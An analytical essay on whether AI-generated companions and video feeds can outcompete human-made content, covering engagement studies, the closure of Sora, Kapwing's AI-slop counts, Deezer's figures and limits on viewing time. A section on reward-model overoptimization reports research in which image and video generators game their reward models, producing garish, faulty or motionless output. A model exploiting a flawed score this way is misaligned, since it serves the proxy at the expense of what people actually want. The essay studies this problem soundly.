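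Of the 575 observations, 276 were "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. For example, some apps had a large "subscribe" button but only a small cross for declining. All five apps had in-app currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much they are spending. Three rewarded users for opening the app each day, and Linky included gambling-style games. In three apps, certain actions raised the level of the "relationship", which unlocked features such as greater intimacy.

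Another 171 observations concerned features that made the AI seem human. The researchers traced 84 to the model's text or pictures and 67 to the app's design, and couldn't separate the two in the other 20. Replika, for instance, shows a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Linky sends many unsolicited messages, often without making clear whether they come from people or AI characters. Linky also accounted for 24 of the 32 observations of erotic or objectifying content.

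These counts don't measure how much each feature affects people, and the researchers saw only the first stage of each app's use. But they judged the text and images to be far below the best available. If a companion app can be popular with mediocre replies, its success must depend partly on other things, such as erotica, daily rewards and notifications. Mobile games used daily rewards and in-app currencies long before generative AI.

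Changing only the chatbot is a better way to isolate the effect of the conversation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of GPT-4o. Some versions had a human name, an informal tone and varied response times, others had extra empathy and warmth, and others had all of these features. Participants chatted for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, without notifications, erotica or anything to buy.

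People wrote more to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a random user of the first would write more than a random user of the second about 57% of the time. The most humanlike version also wrote more, which may have encouraged longer answers. In a game with real stakes, people entrusted the two versions with practically the same amount.

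The results differed between countries in ways the averages did not show. Brazilians were more inclined to use a humanlike chatbot again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants were less inclined to do either when the chatbot had a human name and manner but no extra warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so these results are tentative. If they replicate, a companion that adapts its manner to the person could appeal to more people than any single design.

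### Loneliness and the missing comparison

Companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to one every day for a week. Their average loneliness score was 36.6 before a conversation and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt supportive. They report that the relief from each conversation persisted through the week but did not build up.

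In the same line of research, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The YouTube comparison is a rare case of a generated product outperforming content from a large existing inventory. However, it concerns relief from loneliness, and people can find something comforting without wanting to spend hours a day on it.

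In a longer study, *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

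The comparison was not perfectly even because, as De Freitas points out, the students had briefly met their human partners in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, an advantage of human company that doesn't come from the messages themselves. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots could be "social junk food", pleasant in the moment but less nourishing over time. This would fit the brief relief in the earlier study and the fading mood benefits that Kirk and colleagues found.

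None of these studies measured whether people are more drawn to AI companions than to human company. A survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites comes a little closer. A third had chosen an AI over a person for a conversation about something important, and 31% found AI conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. A teenager might choose the AI because it is more appealing or because it won't tell anyone at school.

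A proper test would give some people an AI companion and others a human partner through the same messaging app for several months. To match the AI's availability, several people would have to play the human partner in shifts and share notes on earlier conversations. Participants would be free to stop at any time, and the researchers would record how often they came back, how long they stayed and whether they saw less of their friends. A third group could have a human partner who answered only in the evenings, which would show how much of a companion's pull comes from being available at any hour.

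## What AI-generated video feeds have shown so far

AI-generated video now appears in two kinds of feed. On TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, users upload AI clips alongside ordinary videos, and a ranking system chooses among them. In apps such as Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora, a video model makes every clip, but users still write the prompts and a ranking system still decides who sees the results. In the feed that Karpathy described, viewers' reactions would also change what the generator makes.

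| Arrangement | Who decides what to make | What a viewer's reactions change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed feed | Users | Which clips the viewer sees | TikTok, YouTube, Instagram |
| All-AI feed | Users, by writing prompts | Which clips the viewer sees | Vibes, Sora |
| Closed-loop feed | The platform's software | Which clips it makes and shows | None announced; Kuaishou's advertising system comes closest |

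In the mixed and all-AI feeds, viewers' reactions can also influence later clips, but only when a creator looks at the view counts and writes a new prompt. Meta's promised "personalized content" might one day let reactions shape new clips without a creator's involvement, but in July 2026 Meta was still describing it to investors as a future development.

### Vibes

When Meta launched Vibes in September 2025, it presented the feed as a place to find, remix and make AI videos, and promised that it would become "more personalized over time". The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video feed "Vibes" in Europe* explains that the feed learns what users like and tailors its suggestions, which is what any ranked feed does.

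Early usage figures for Vibes are hard to interpret because it began as part of the Meta AI app, which also contains a chatbot. Çelebi (2025), in *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users*, cites estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that the app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in the weeks after Vibes launched, and daily installs from under 200,000 to 300,000. The timing suggests that Vibes attracted users, but the figures include people who only wanted the chatbot. Some of the new users may also have been curious about Sora, which launched a few days later and required an invitation.

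In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said of Vibes that "retention is looking good so far", without giving a number. Meta did report that people were generating more than ten times as many images and videos in the Meta AI app as before the launch. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta said the number of people generating media in the app each day had tripled in a year. Both figures measure how much people make, and people who enjoy making images and videos may not want to watch other people's.

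Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in early 2026. It cited "strong early traction" but again gave no figures (TechBriefly, *Meta confirms standalone Vibes app to compete with OpenAI Sora*, 2026). TestingCatalog's *Meta tests standalone Vibes web app, new AI video creation tool* (2026) reports that Meta ran the mobile test in Brazil and Mexico. A week later, TestingCatalog's *Early look* (2026) described a working web version with a timeline editor, lip-syncing and music, and concluded that Vibes was turning from a feed into a studio. If so, Meta may have found more demand for the video-making tools than for the clips.

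Vibes was still available in the summer of 2026, but its separate app had a small audience. AppGoblin estimates that the Android version had 1.4 million installs, about 81,000 of them in the latest four weeks, and 136,000 monthly users. If everyone who installed it in those four weeks opened it at least once, then about 55,000 of the roughly 1.3 million people who had installed it earlier, or 4%, were still using it. These estimates leave out iPhones and everyone who watches Vibes inside the Meta AI app, so total use could be much higher. Instagram, by comparison, had 2 billion daily users. Zuckerberg did not mention Vibes in his opening remarks to investors in January or July 2026, although in July he listed several other new apps.

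### Sora

OpenAI released the Sora app, which had ten-second clips, on 30 September 2025. *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps* calls it "TikTok-style". Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to short video elsewhere.

Sora grew quickly at first. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) cites an estimate that the app was downloaded 100,000 times on its first day, even though people needed an invitation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. An article from Fudan University cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that put downloads in the last quarter of 2025 at more than 8 million. But by January, downloads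 had fallen 45%, and Sora had dropped out of the top 100 apps on American iPhones.

Downloads are a poor measure of how strongly a feed holds people's attention, because most users install it only once. An app can attract fewer new users while existing ones watch more each week. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people returned to Sora or how long they watched. Sora's best quarter also had no visible effect on its largest rivals. Meta reported that US viewing time on Instagram Reels rose more than 30% from the year before, although Sora was probably too small to affect that figure.

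If OpenAI meant what it wrote, it designed Sora to be less absorbing than it could have been and deliberately tried not to build Karpathy's machine. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and wanted people to create more than they consumed. According to its published feed philosophy, users could tell the ranking system in ordinary language what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalization for teenagers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that he wanted to avoid an "RL-optimized slop feed" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). Outsiders can't check how closely the ranking followed these principles, and its inputs included views and likes.

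Much of Sora's early appeal probably came from videos of friends. Users could record their face and voice once, then appear in clips made by themselves or by people they had given permission. The feed favoured people the user knew. A clip of your flatmate losing a boxing match to a goose passes the inventory test almost by default, like the father's dance video imagined earlier, but it may be funny mainly because it shows your flatmate.

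That appeal depends on the flatmate using the app. When a few friends lose interest, the others have fewer people to put in their clips and fewer people to show them to. Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether TikTok's format can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Meta has since tried to make generation more social, and its *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* advertises an image model that draws on Instagram for "social context". But some people object to appearing in other people's pictures, and Instagram removed an option that would have let users generate images of someone by mentioning their profile.

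### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the last day of the app and 24 September as the last day of the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI attributed Sora's closure to demands on its resources, saying that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the physical world for robotics (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Axios reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power during a shortage, while OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that unprofitable, energy-hungry products were the obvious ones to cut before a possible stock market listing. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora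 video generator* (2026) reports that the app's income did not seem to justify its costs and that, according to industry sources, the model had fallen behind its competitors.

A different explanation for Sora's shutdown appeared in July, after Altman talked about TikTok on a podcast. He said he had deliberately got himself addicted to TikTok to learn how it worked while OpenAI was building Sora, and he deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) claims in its headline that OpenAI shut down Sora "for the same reason", but its summary contradicts this, saying that Sora consumed too much compute.

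The facts fit the explanation about cost much better than the claim that OpenAI closed the app for being too compelling. A closure for that reason would be strong evidence for Karpathy's view. OpenAI also closed the API and dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT, neither of which required an endless feed. If compulsive scrolling had been the problem, the company could have removed the feed and kept selling the model. Altman's anecdote is about TikTok, where a ranking system kept him watching what were presumably mostly human-made videos for three hours.

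When Sora launched, Altman wrote that most users should feel after six months that the app had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would discontinue it if they did not and the company could not fix the problem. OpenAI closed the app almost exactly six months later, but its statement did not mention this test.

High costs don't show that people found the clips dull. In November 2025, Forbes reported an analyst's estimate that a ten-second Sora video cost about $1.30 to generate. At the advertising revenue of $2 per thousand views assumed earlier, such a clip needs 650 views to pay for itself. Suppose the average user watched 100 clips a day and made two. Each clip would get an average of 50 views and earn 10 cents. For OpenAI to break even with users still making two clips a day, each user would have had to watch 1,300 a day, or about 3.6 hours of video. OpenAI made the problem worse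 by encouraging people to create clips, since every clip adds to the cost and only views can bring in advertising money.

Sora and Vibes count against the simple prediction that any feed full of AI video will beat TikTok because the video is so compelling. Both apps had capable models, heavy publicity and a large company behind them, and neither became a serious rival. They are much weaker evidence about a closed loop, because neither company has said that it trained its generator on viewers' reactions. Someone who thinks such a loop would be irresistible could still have expected Sora to fade once the novelty wore off. The apps also lacked much of what draws people to TikTok, such as news, celebrities and millions of established creators, so their weakness may have had little to do with the clips.

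### AI clips in ordinary feeds

AI clips have done far better on the big platforms, where they compete with everything else. Besides the shape-changing creature with 362 million views, *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a 60-second melodrama about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. It had 186.5 million views, even though the ginger cat has human fingers and the luxury car appears to have an extra leg.

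In December 2025, the Guardian reported on a study of 15,000 of the world's most popular YouTube channels by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. Kapwing found 278 channels that consisted entirely of AI slop. Together they had 63 billion views, or more than 200 million each on average.

These totals, like the creature's view count, don't show that AI clips are more compelling than the best human ones. A TikTok video in which the film-maker Zach King seems to fly on a broomstick had more than two billion views before video generators worked well. That is several times as many as either AI hit, though King's video has had longer to accumulate them. A view may last only a few seconds, and Li and Banks mention concerns that bots inflate engagement. The AI hits are also the most successful of an enormous number of clips, most of which hardly anyone saw.

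In June 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos it was shown, rather than selecting popular ones. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 294 of them, or 59%, were slop, about three times the rate on YouTube. Kapwing also examined 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 popular categories and found the highest share of slop in children's content, at 57%.

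The 59% figure is imprecise. Even if the 500 videos had been independent draws, chance could have moved the result by about four percentage points in either direction. They all came from one account, so the day, the country and the first few clips may have affected the result more than chance did. Kapwing's definition covers clips with obviously AI-generated pictures, but also low-quality compilations with an AI script and voiceover, which may use footage that people filmed. It would miss AI clips good enough to pass for real. Kapwing sells video software and benefits from the publicity that a startling number brings, although that doesn't make the count wrong.

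Kapwing also used a new account. TikTok has almost no information about a new user, so it bases its recommendations on what other people watch. An established user who skips AI clips may see far fewer of them, and one who likes them may see more. Even a reliable count would measure only exposure, not whether the viewer enjoyed the AI clips, watched them to the end or wanted another.

### How volume can fill a feed

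AI clips could make up most of a feed even if they were less appealing than human-made ones on average. They are very cheap to produce, so there can be many more of them, and a larger pool gives a ranking system more highly appealing clips to choose from.

Suppose the appeal of human-made clips follows a bell curve, and a platform serves only those more than three standard deviations above the average. That is about one clip in 740. Now suppose users upload ten AI clips for every human one. The AI clips vary as much as the human ones but are on average half a standard deviation less appealing. If the platform still serves the same number of clips and always picks the best, then:

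- AI clips take about 60% of the feed, close to Kapwing's figure.
- A given AI clip is still only about 15% as likely to get into the feed as a given human one.
- The least appealing clip in the feed is now 3.27 standard deviations above the human average, compared with 3.00 before.

Viewers gain only about a quarter of a standard deviation here, because better clips have replaced the weakest ones. That gain doesn't require any kind of clip that people couldn't have made. The ten-to-one ratio is an assumption that Kapwing's study does not test. Inferring the appeal of AI clips from their share of the feed would also require their share of uploads and some assurance that the ranking treats AI and human-made clips alike.

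Money helps explain why so many people make AI-generated videos. Li and Banks note that TikTok's rewards programme requires 100,000 views in the past 30 days, which makes viral AI content worth producing. A creator who can generate fifty clips in an evening needs only one to go viral. People who call such clips tasteless in their own feeds may still make them for the money.

### The opposite pattern on Deezer

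Music is a useful comparison because the streaming service Deezer has published figures for both uploads and listening. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1–3% of streams.

Even that figure overstates how much people listened to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by bots that play a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If the same proportion applied to the latest figures, AI tracks would account for about 0.15–0.45% of streams from real listeners.

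The few plays AI music gets on Deezer don't show that listeners strongly dislike it. New uploads compete with decades of existing recordings, and most new songs by people get few plays as well. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners have to look for them or come across them in a playlist. If TikTok adopted the same rule, the AI share of a new user's feed would fall from 59% to nearly nothing, even if viewers' tastes stayed the same. Both platforms' figures depend heavily on what the ranking is allowed to pick. Deezer's figures do rule out the idea that a flood of generated content will capture people's attention by volume alone.

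### Liking, watching and what platforms do about it

Many people say they dislike AI clips. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop, written between January 2023 and October 2025. Posters complained of merged bodies, nonsensical plots and a disturbing amount of animal cruelty. Others found the clips entertaining, and some thought the clips' peculiar logic had ruined their attention span. The researchers searched for "AI slop", a usually derogatory phrase, so the sample can't be used to infer what the average viewer thinks. Some people in the sample disapprove of these videos but evidently watch many of them. They may want to watch the videos without liking them, or they may enjoy complaining about them.

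Tests in which viewers rate AI-made and conventional video are more informative, and market researchers have run some on advertisements. The research firm NielsenIQ reported in December 2024 that people found AI-generated ads more "annoying", "boring" and "confusing" than conventional ones. But a month earlier, viewers recruited by the testing company System1 had given Coca-Cola's AI remake of its 1995 Christmas lorry advertisement 5.9 stars, even as many people online mocked it. The human-made original also scored 5.9, the highest score on System1's scale, so the remake could not have beaten it. The remake also reused the original's story and music, and benefited from decades of nostalgia for it. Video models have improved greatly since both tests, and neither test measured whether people would keep watching a series of such clips.

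Kuaishou's live test of generated advertisements, in which revenue rose by about 1%, came closer to the conditions of a feed. To test ordinary entertainment clips, a platform could hide all AI videos from a random group of users and see whether they watched less or came back less often. Large platforms routinely run such experiments on other features.

Platforms' public responses to AI-generated video have differed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, lists new restrictions on nearly every major service. Pinterest lets users reduce the amount of AI content they see, and Snapchat has said it will no longer recommend videos made wholly by AI in Spotlight, its short-video feed. Hutchinson concludes that the companies overestimated people's enthusiasm for AI. By contrast, Li and Banks cite an interview in which a Facebook executive said that the platform treats AI clips like any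 others and shows users more of them if they like or share them.

Snapchat's decision is some evidence that AI clips were not adding much viewing time, since a company would be reluctant to give up a large increase. But a platform might restrict AI clips even if its users watched them avidly, because advertisers may not want to appear next to bizarre clips and human creators may leave if they can't get seen.

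## Why stronger optimization can stop adding appeal

Sora and Vibes don't show what happens when a developer optimizes generated video hard for people's reactions. Experiments with language, image and video models come closer to showing this, and in them improvement often slows, stops or reverses. One cause is that the training score stops accurately measuring what people want. Another is that viewers provide too little feedback. Even with a perfect score and unlimited feedback, people have limited time and get tired of things.

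### When the score stops tracking the viewer

A generator trained against a reward model improves the predicted reaction, which may differ from the real one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the two can diverge. Human judgements were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model to train other reward models, most of them much smaller. They then optimized answers against one of the newly trained models and tracked the original model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

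The true reward rose at first and later fell, even while the imitator's score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. When a system picks the best of *N* answers, the true reward follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

With reinforcement learning it follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

In both formulas, *α* sets how much optimization helps and *β* sets how quickly errors in the score reduce the gain. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the gain from best-of-*N* selection peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) = 5.

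| Items to choose from | Divergence in nats | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.6 | 2.30 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.4 | 2.47 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 1.4 × 10²² | 50 | 7.1 | 2.07 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

In this example, choosing from 10²² items gives a worse result than choosing from a million. But the lower rows extrapolate far beyond the tested range. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on choices among up to 1,000 answers and confirmed its prediction only up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

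With the same coefficients, reinforcement learning would peak at *d* = e⁹, or about 8,100, far beyond anything tested. But each method has its own coefficients, so this doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safe from the problem. With *β* at 0.4, its peak comes at a *d* of about 4.5, with a true reward of 1.8. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more nats than selection did for the same improvement. The earlier comparison of selection and generation assumed an ideal generator that wastes no nats, so it overstated how efficient real generators are.

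Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it well past the length readers want. Random error alone can't explain the decline. If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would raise the true reward less than the score, but the true reward would never fall.

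### Garish pictures and motionless videos

The same problem is visible in the output of image generators. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator's pictures became severely over-saturated at around the 160th training step, even as its score on a reward model of human preferences kept rising. Training on a different reward model made the pictures unnaturally dark.

Saturation is one of the dimensions on which an animal's response might keep rising. The over-saturated pictures were arguably a supernormal stimulus for the reward model, but not for people. The images optimized for brain activity may have had the same fault, since some of their features exploited quirks of the model that predicted that activity.

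*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained an image model on several rewards. One predicted human preference, another used an object detector to check that the picture contained what the prompt asked for, and a third judged how well the picture matched the prompt. Training on each one produced images with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining the preference model and the detector helped only partly.

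The researchers then tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty and one sound image. The preference model they had used for training scored the sound image higher 53% of the time, barely above chance. The best of the eight reached 68%, counting ties as half, and two did worse than chance.

Training the generator on the preference model's flawed scores still raised its realism on a standard benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45 and its aesthetic score from 0.38 to 0.61. When Hong and colleagues added a new reward for avoiding faults, realism rose further, to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell to 0.55.

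For video, Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained a small open model, Wan2.1, against a fixed score:

| Training steps | Score | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

The score improved while the videos became much more static. At step 500, the reward model already scored generated videos well above real ones. These results come from the gentler version of the experiment, in which training also kept the generator close to real footage. Without that constraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100. *Diffusion-DRF* likewise found that training a video model on one existing reward model made the video model worse almost from the start, while training on another improved it for a time before it declined.

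A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, seems mainly to delay the problem. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), image models trained with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached similar scores. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on language models as stopping training early.

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong qualities before any optimization begins. Character.AI's evaluator, for example, praised the camera work in a shot where the camera never moved and approved the physics of clips with hovering ghosts and flying people. Bril explains that its training data paired high-quality internet videos with footage that the team had damaged or generated badly. Surface polish was the easiest difference to learn, so the evaluator learned that instead of storytelling or physics.

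The team then paired real footage with AI footage. This could have taught the evaluator merely to detect AI, so they encoded both kinds of video the same way and used the same method to judge each quality in both. Bril reports a substantial improvement but gives no figures.

Watch time can mislead a reward model too. If people watch popular channels longer because they like the presenters, and those channels also have better lighting, the model may attribute the longer watch time to the lighting. A generator trained on its predictions would then make well-lit clips that lack what kept people watching.

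The researchers in these experiments judged visual quality and didn't measure how long people would look, so their results don't show that the spoiled images and videos would fail in a feed. The cat melodrama with 186.5 million views starred a cat with human fingers, so a duplicated limb may not drive away many viewers, and might even attract some. Motionless or blurred clips would probably do worse. The best evidence from real users comes from Meta's companion chatbot, where the version with an unusually high predicted score lowered engagement.

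### Retraining on fresh reactions

When the reward model's score becomes inaccurate for the kinds of clips the generator now makes, a platform can correct it by showing people those clips, recording their reactions and retraining the model on them.

Gao and colleagues worked out what this could achieve if *α* and *β* stayed the same in every round and the distances *d* added up. With *k* rounds that each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

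*R*ₖ(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*),

which equals *k* · *R*(*d*/*k*). Four rounds would therefore raise the highest possible true reward to four times its original value, from 1.8 to 7.2 in the example with *β* at 0.4. If this held indefinitely, inaccurate scores would slow Karpathy's optimizer down but never stop it.

Actual retraining has brought diminishing gains. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with a small language model, again using a large reward model in place of people. After one round, the true reward turned negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. For most methods, however, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

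The most reliable approach was to train the reward model on the data from every round and restart the language model from its original state each time. Language models that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover. This counts against the formula, because the distances can add up only if each round continues from where the previous one stopped. However, Wolf and colleagues found that a compromise between restarting and continuing produced steady improvement, especially with a larger reward model.

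Su and colleagues updated their video-scoring model ten times for every update to the generator. Retraining alone did not keep motion high. In one run, motion rose to 89.7 and then fell to 19.4 by step 750. Their final method also tied the generator to real videos that people preferred, and motion was 86.7 after 600 steps.

However, this safeguard works partly by withdrawing the reward once a generated clip scores as high as a matching real video. That makes sense for a developer who wants realistic clips, but it doesn't train the generator to make anything stronger than the real ones. A platform that wanted supernormal videos would have to loosen the tie to real videos and learn from viewers how they react to clips beyond the range of existing footage.

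### How many viewers it takes to learn something

Suppose a change to a clip raises its click rate from 5% to 5.05%. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual formula for the number of viewings each version needs:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*².

Here *p* is the average of the two click rates and *δ* is their difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p* at 0.05025 and *δ* at 0.0005, *n* is about three million.

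| Change in click rate | Relative rise | Viewings per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.05% | 1% | 3.0 million |
| 5% to 5.5% | 10% | 31,000 |
| 5% to 10% | 100% | 435 |

Scarce feedback therefore makes it hard to refine a clip, though a platform can still easily notice a sensational one. If a generator produced a clip that was twice as clickable, a platform would know after fewer than a thousand viewings. But most gains in the advertising experiments were a few per cent, and an optimizer that improves clips in small steps needs to detect small differences.

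Clicks are especially uninformative because they are rare. Najmi (2016), in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The number of observations needed to detect a given percentage change grows with the square of this coefficient. The coefficient is 4.36 for an event that happens 5% of the time, compared with 0.047 for the heights of American women. Najmi, who worked at Google, notes that mature online services often consider a 1% change worth having, so they need to detect changes this small.

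Repeat viewings by the same person add less information than viewings by different people, because one person's reactions tend to be similar. At Apple, Zhou and colleagues found that accounting for this could lengthen an experiment from one week to four. If each viewing had to come from a different person, and each person joined only one test a day, Instagram's 2 billion daily users would be enough for about 330 daily tests of a 1% change.

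A clip made for one viewer is much harder to evaluate than one shown to many people, because that viewer will probably see it only once. A clip with a 5% click rate has a 95% chance of getting no click on a single viewing, so a missing click is almost no evidence that the clip was bad.

### Pooling lessons across clips

A platform doesn't have to learn about each clip separately. For instance, ByteDance's reward model learned from a million pairs of advertisements and could then score one that nobody had seen. A generator also lets a platform test many features at once. Suppose it varies a hundred features at random, so that half of all clips have a faster first cut, half have a deeper voice, and so on. Every viewing counts towards all hundred comparisons, so about six million viewings could test the whole set, whereas separate tests would need 600 million.

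This works well if each feature has about the same effect regardless of the others. But a deeper voice may suit a ghost story and ruin a joke. When features interact like this, the platform has to test combinations of them, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as features are added.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the appeal of possible items follows a bell curve, and a developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of items. If every item is suitable for every request, the average gain, in standard deviations, can't exceed

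√(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*M*)}),

where *K* is the divergence in nats. A million comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations, a billion allow 6.5, and a trillion allow 7.5. To make a gain of ten standard deviations possible, a platform would need about 2.6 × 10²¹ comparisons.

The limit is so severe because each item's appeal in the model is independent of every other's. With *M* comparisons, the developer learns about at most 2*M* items and nothing about the rest, so a generator can do no better than a ranking system with an inventory of 2*M* items. If the same features make many items appealing, each comparison also provides information about items nobody has seen, and the limit no longer applies.

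Yet the researchers found similarly diminishing returns with real reward models, which can generalize from one answer to another. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*). The pattern held when about a third of the labels were wrong. They used a large model as the judge and chose among at most 8,192 answers, or about 8 nats. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences and training the generator to future work.

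Watch time should help, because every viewing produces a measurement, while only one in twenty produces a click. If the standard deviation of watch time were about equal to its mean, detecting a 1% rise would take about 160,000 viewings per version, roughly a nineteenth of the number needed with clicks. When people leave also gives the developer a clue about what went wrong. But a platform ultimately wants people to come back, and it can measure whether they did only once per person per day. A generator optimized for watch time alone might learn to make clips that people find hard to stop watching but remember as unpleasant.

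### The hours people have

Viewing time has a limit that no generator can raise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025 Americans averaged 9.03 hours a day of sleep, 5.16 hours of leisure and sport, 1.99 hours of household activities and 1.21 hours of eating and drinking.

Video already takes up half of that leisure time. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* reports an analysis of the same survey by the trade body VAB, which puts watching video at 2 hours 37 minutes a day and socializing, the next largest use, at 35 minutes. Viewing would roughly double if it took over all leisure and sport, and would rise less than sixfold even if it took over every waking hour.

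These figures leave out much of what people watch while doing something else. According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), Ampere Analysis found that American and British adults spend 11 hours a day with media when overlapping activities are counted separately, including 1 hour 46 minutes on social media and 1 hour 35 minutes on YouTube. A third of YouTube's users say they put it on when they want something in the background. A generative feed could gain this kind of viewing without taking time from anything else, but a video that people barely look at can hardly be a supernormal stimulus.

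Strong competition for time also means that hours rise more slowly than appeal. Suppose social media's share of leisure is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is its appeal and *b* is the combined appeal of everything else. Suppose also that all 1 hour 46 minutes of social media use falls within the 5.16 hours of leisure, which is only roughly true because the two figures come from different surveys.

| Pull of social media | Hours a day |
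|---|---|
| Present level | 1.8 |
| Doubled | 2.6 |
| Ten times as strong | 4.3 |
| A hundred times as strong | 5.1 |

A feed with a hundred times the pull would get less than three times the hours. Even that may be an overestimate, because *b* doesn't stay constant. People get sleepier when they scroll past midnight and hungrier when they skip lunch, so the alternatives become more attractive the longer someone puts them off.

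Other measures have different ceilings. If people watch 60% of the average clip, completion can rise by at most two-thirds. The amount of money someone would accept to give up the app for a month has no obvious maximum. So if hours levelled off, that would not prove that wanting had levelled off too, because the person might have no hours left.

The limits of screens and eyes, like the one Magnus's butterflies reached, matter less here because they apply to single dimensions such as brightness or cutting speed, and clips can differ in many other ways.

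The remaining room for growth still matters. An extra hour of use a day would be a huge commercial success, and it could do real damage to a teenager who is already short of sleep. The limit mainly rules out the most dramatic predictions, at least those about time.

### Wear-out and resistance

A strong stimulus can lose its effect when people see it too often. In *Advertising Repetition*, Schmidt and Eisend (2015) combined the results of many experiments and found that attitudes to a repeated advertisement peaked at about ten exposures. Whole formats can also wear out. One of the first banner ads, on HotWired in 1994, reportedly got a click from 44% of the people who saw it, while the ads in the Taboola study got well under 1%. Early web users were unusually curious, so wear-out probably explains only part of the difference.

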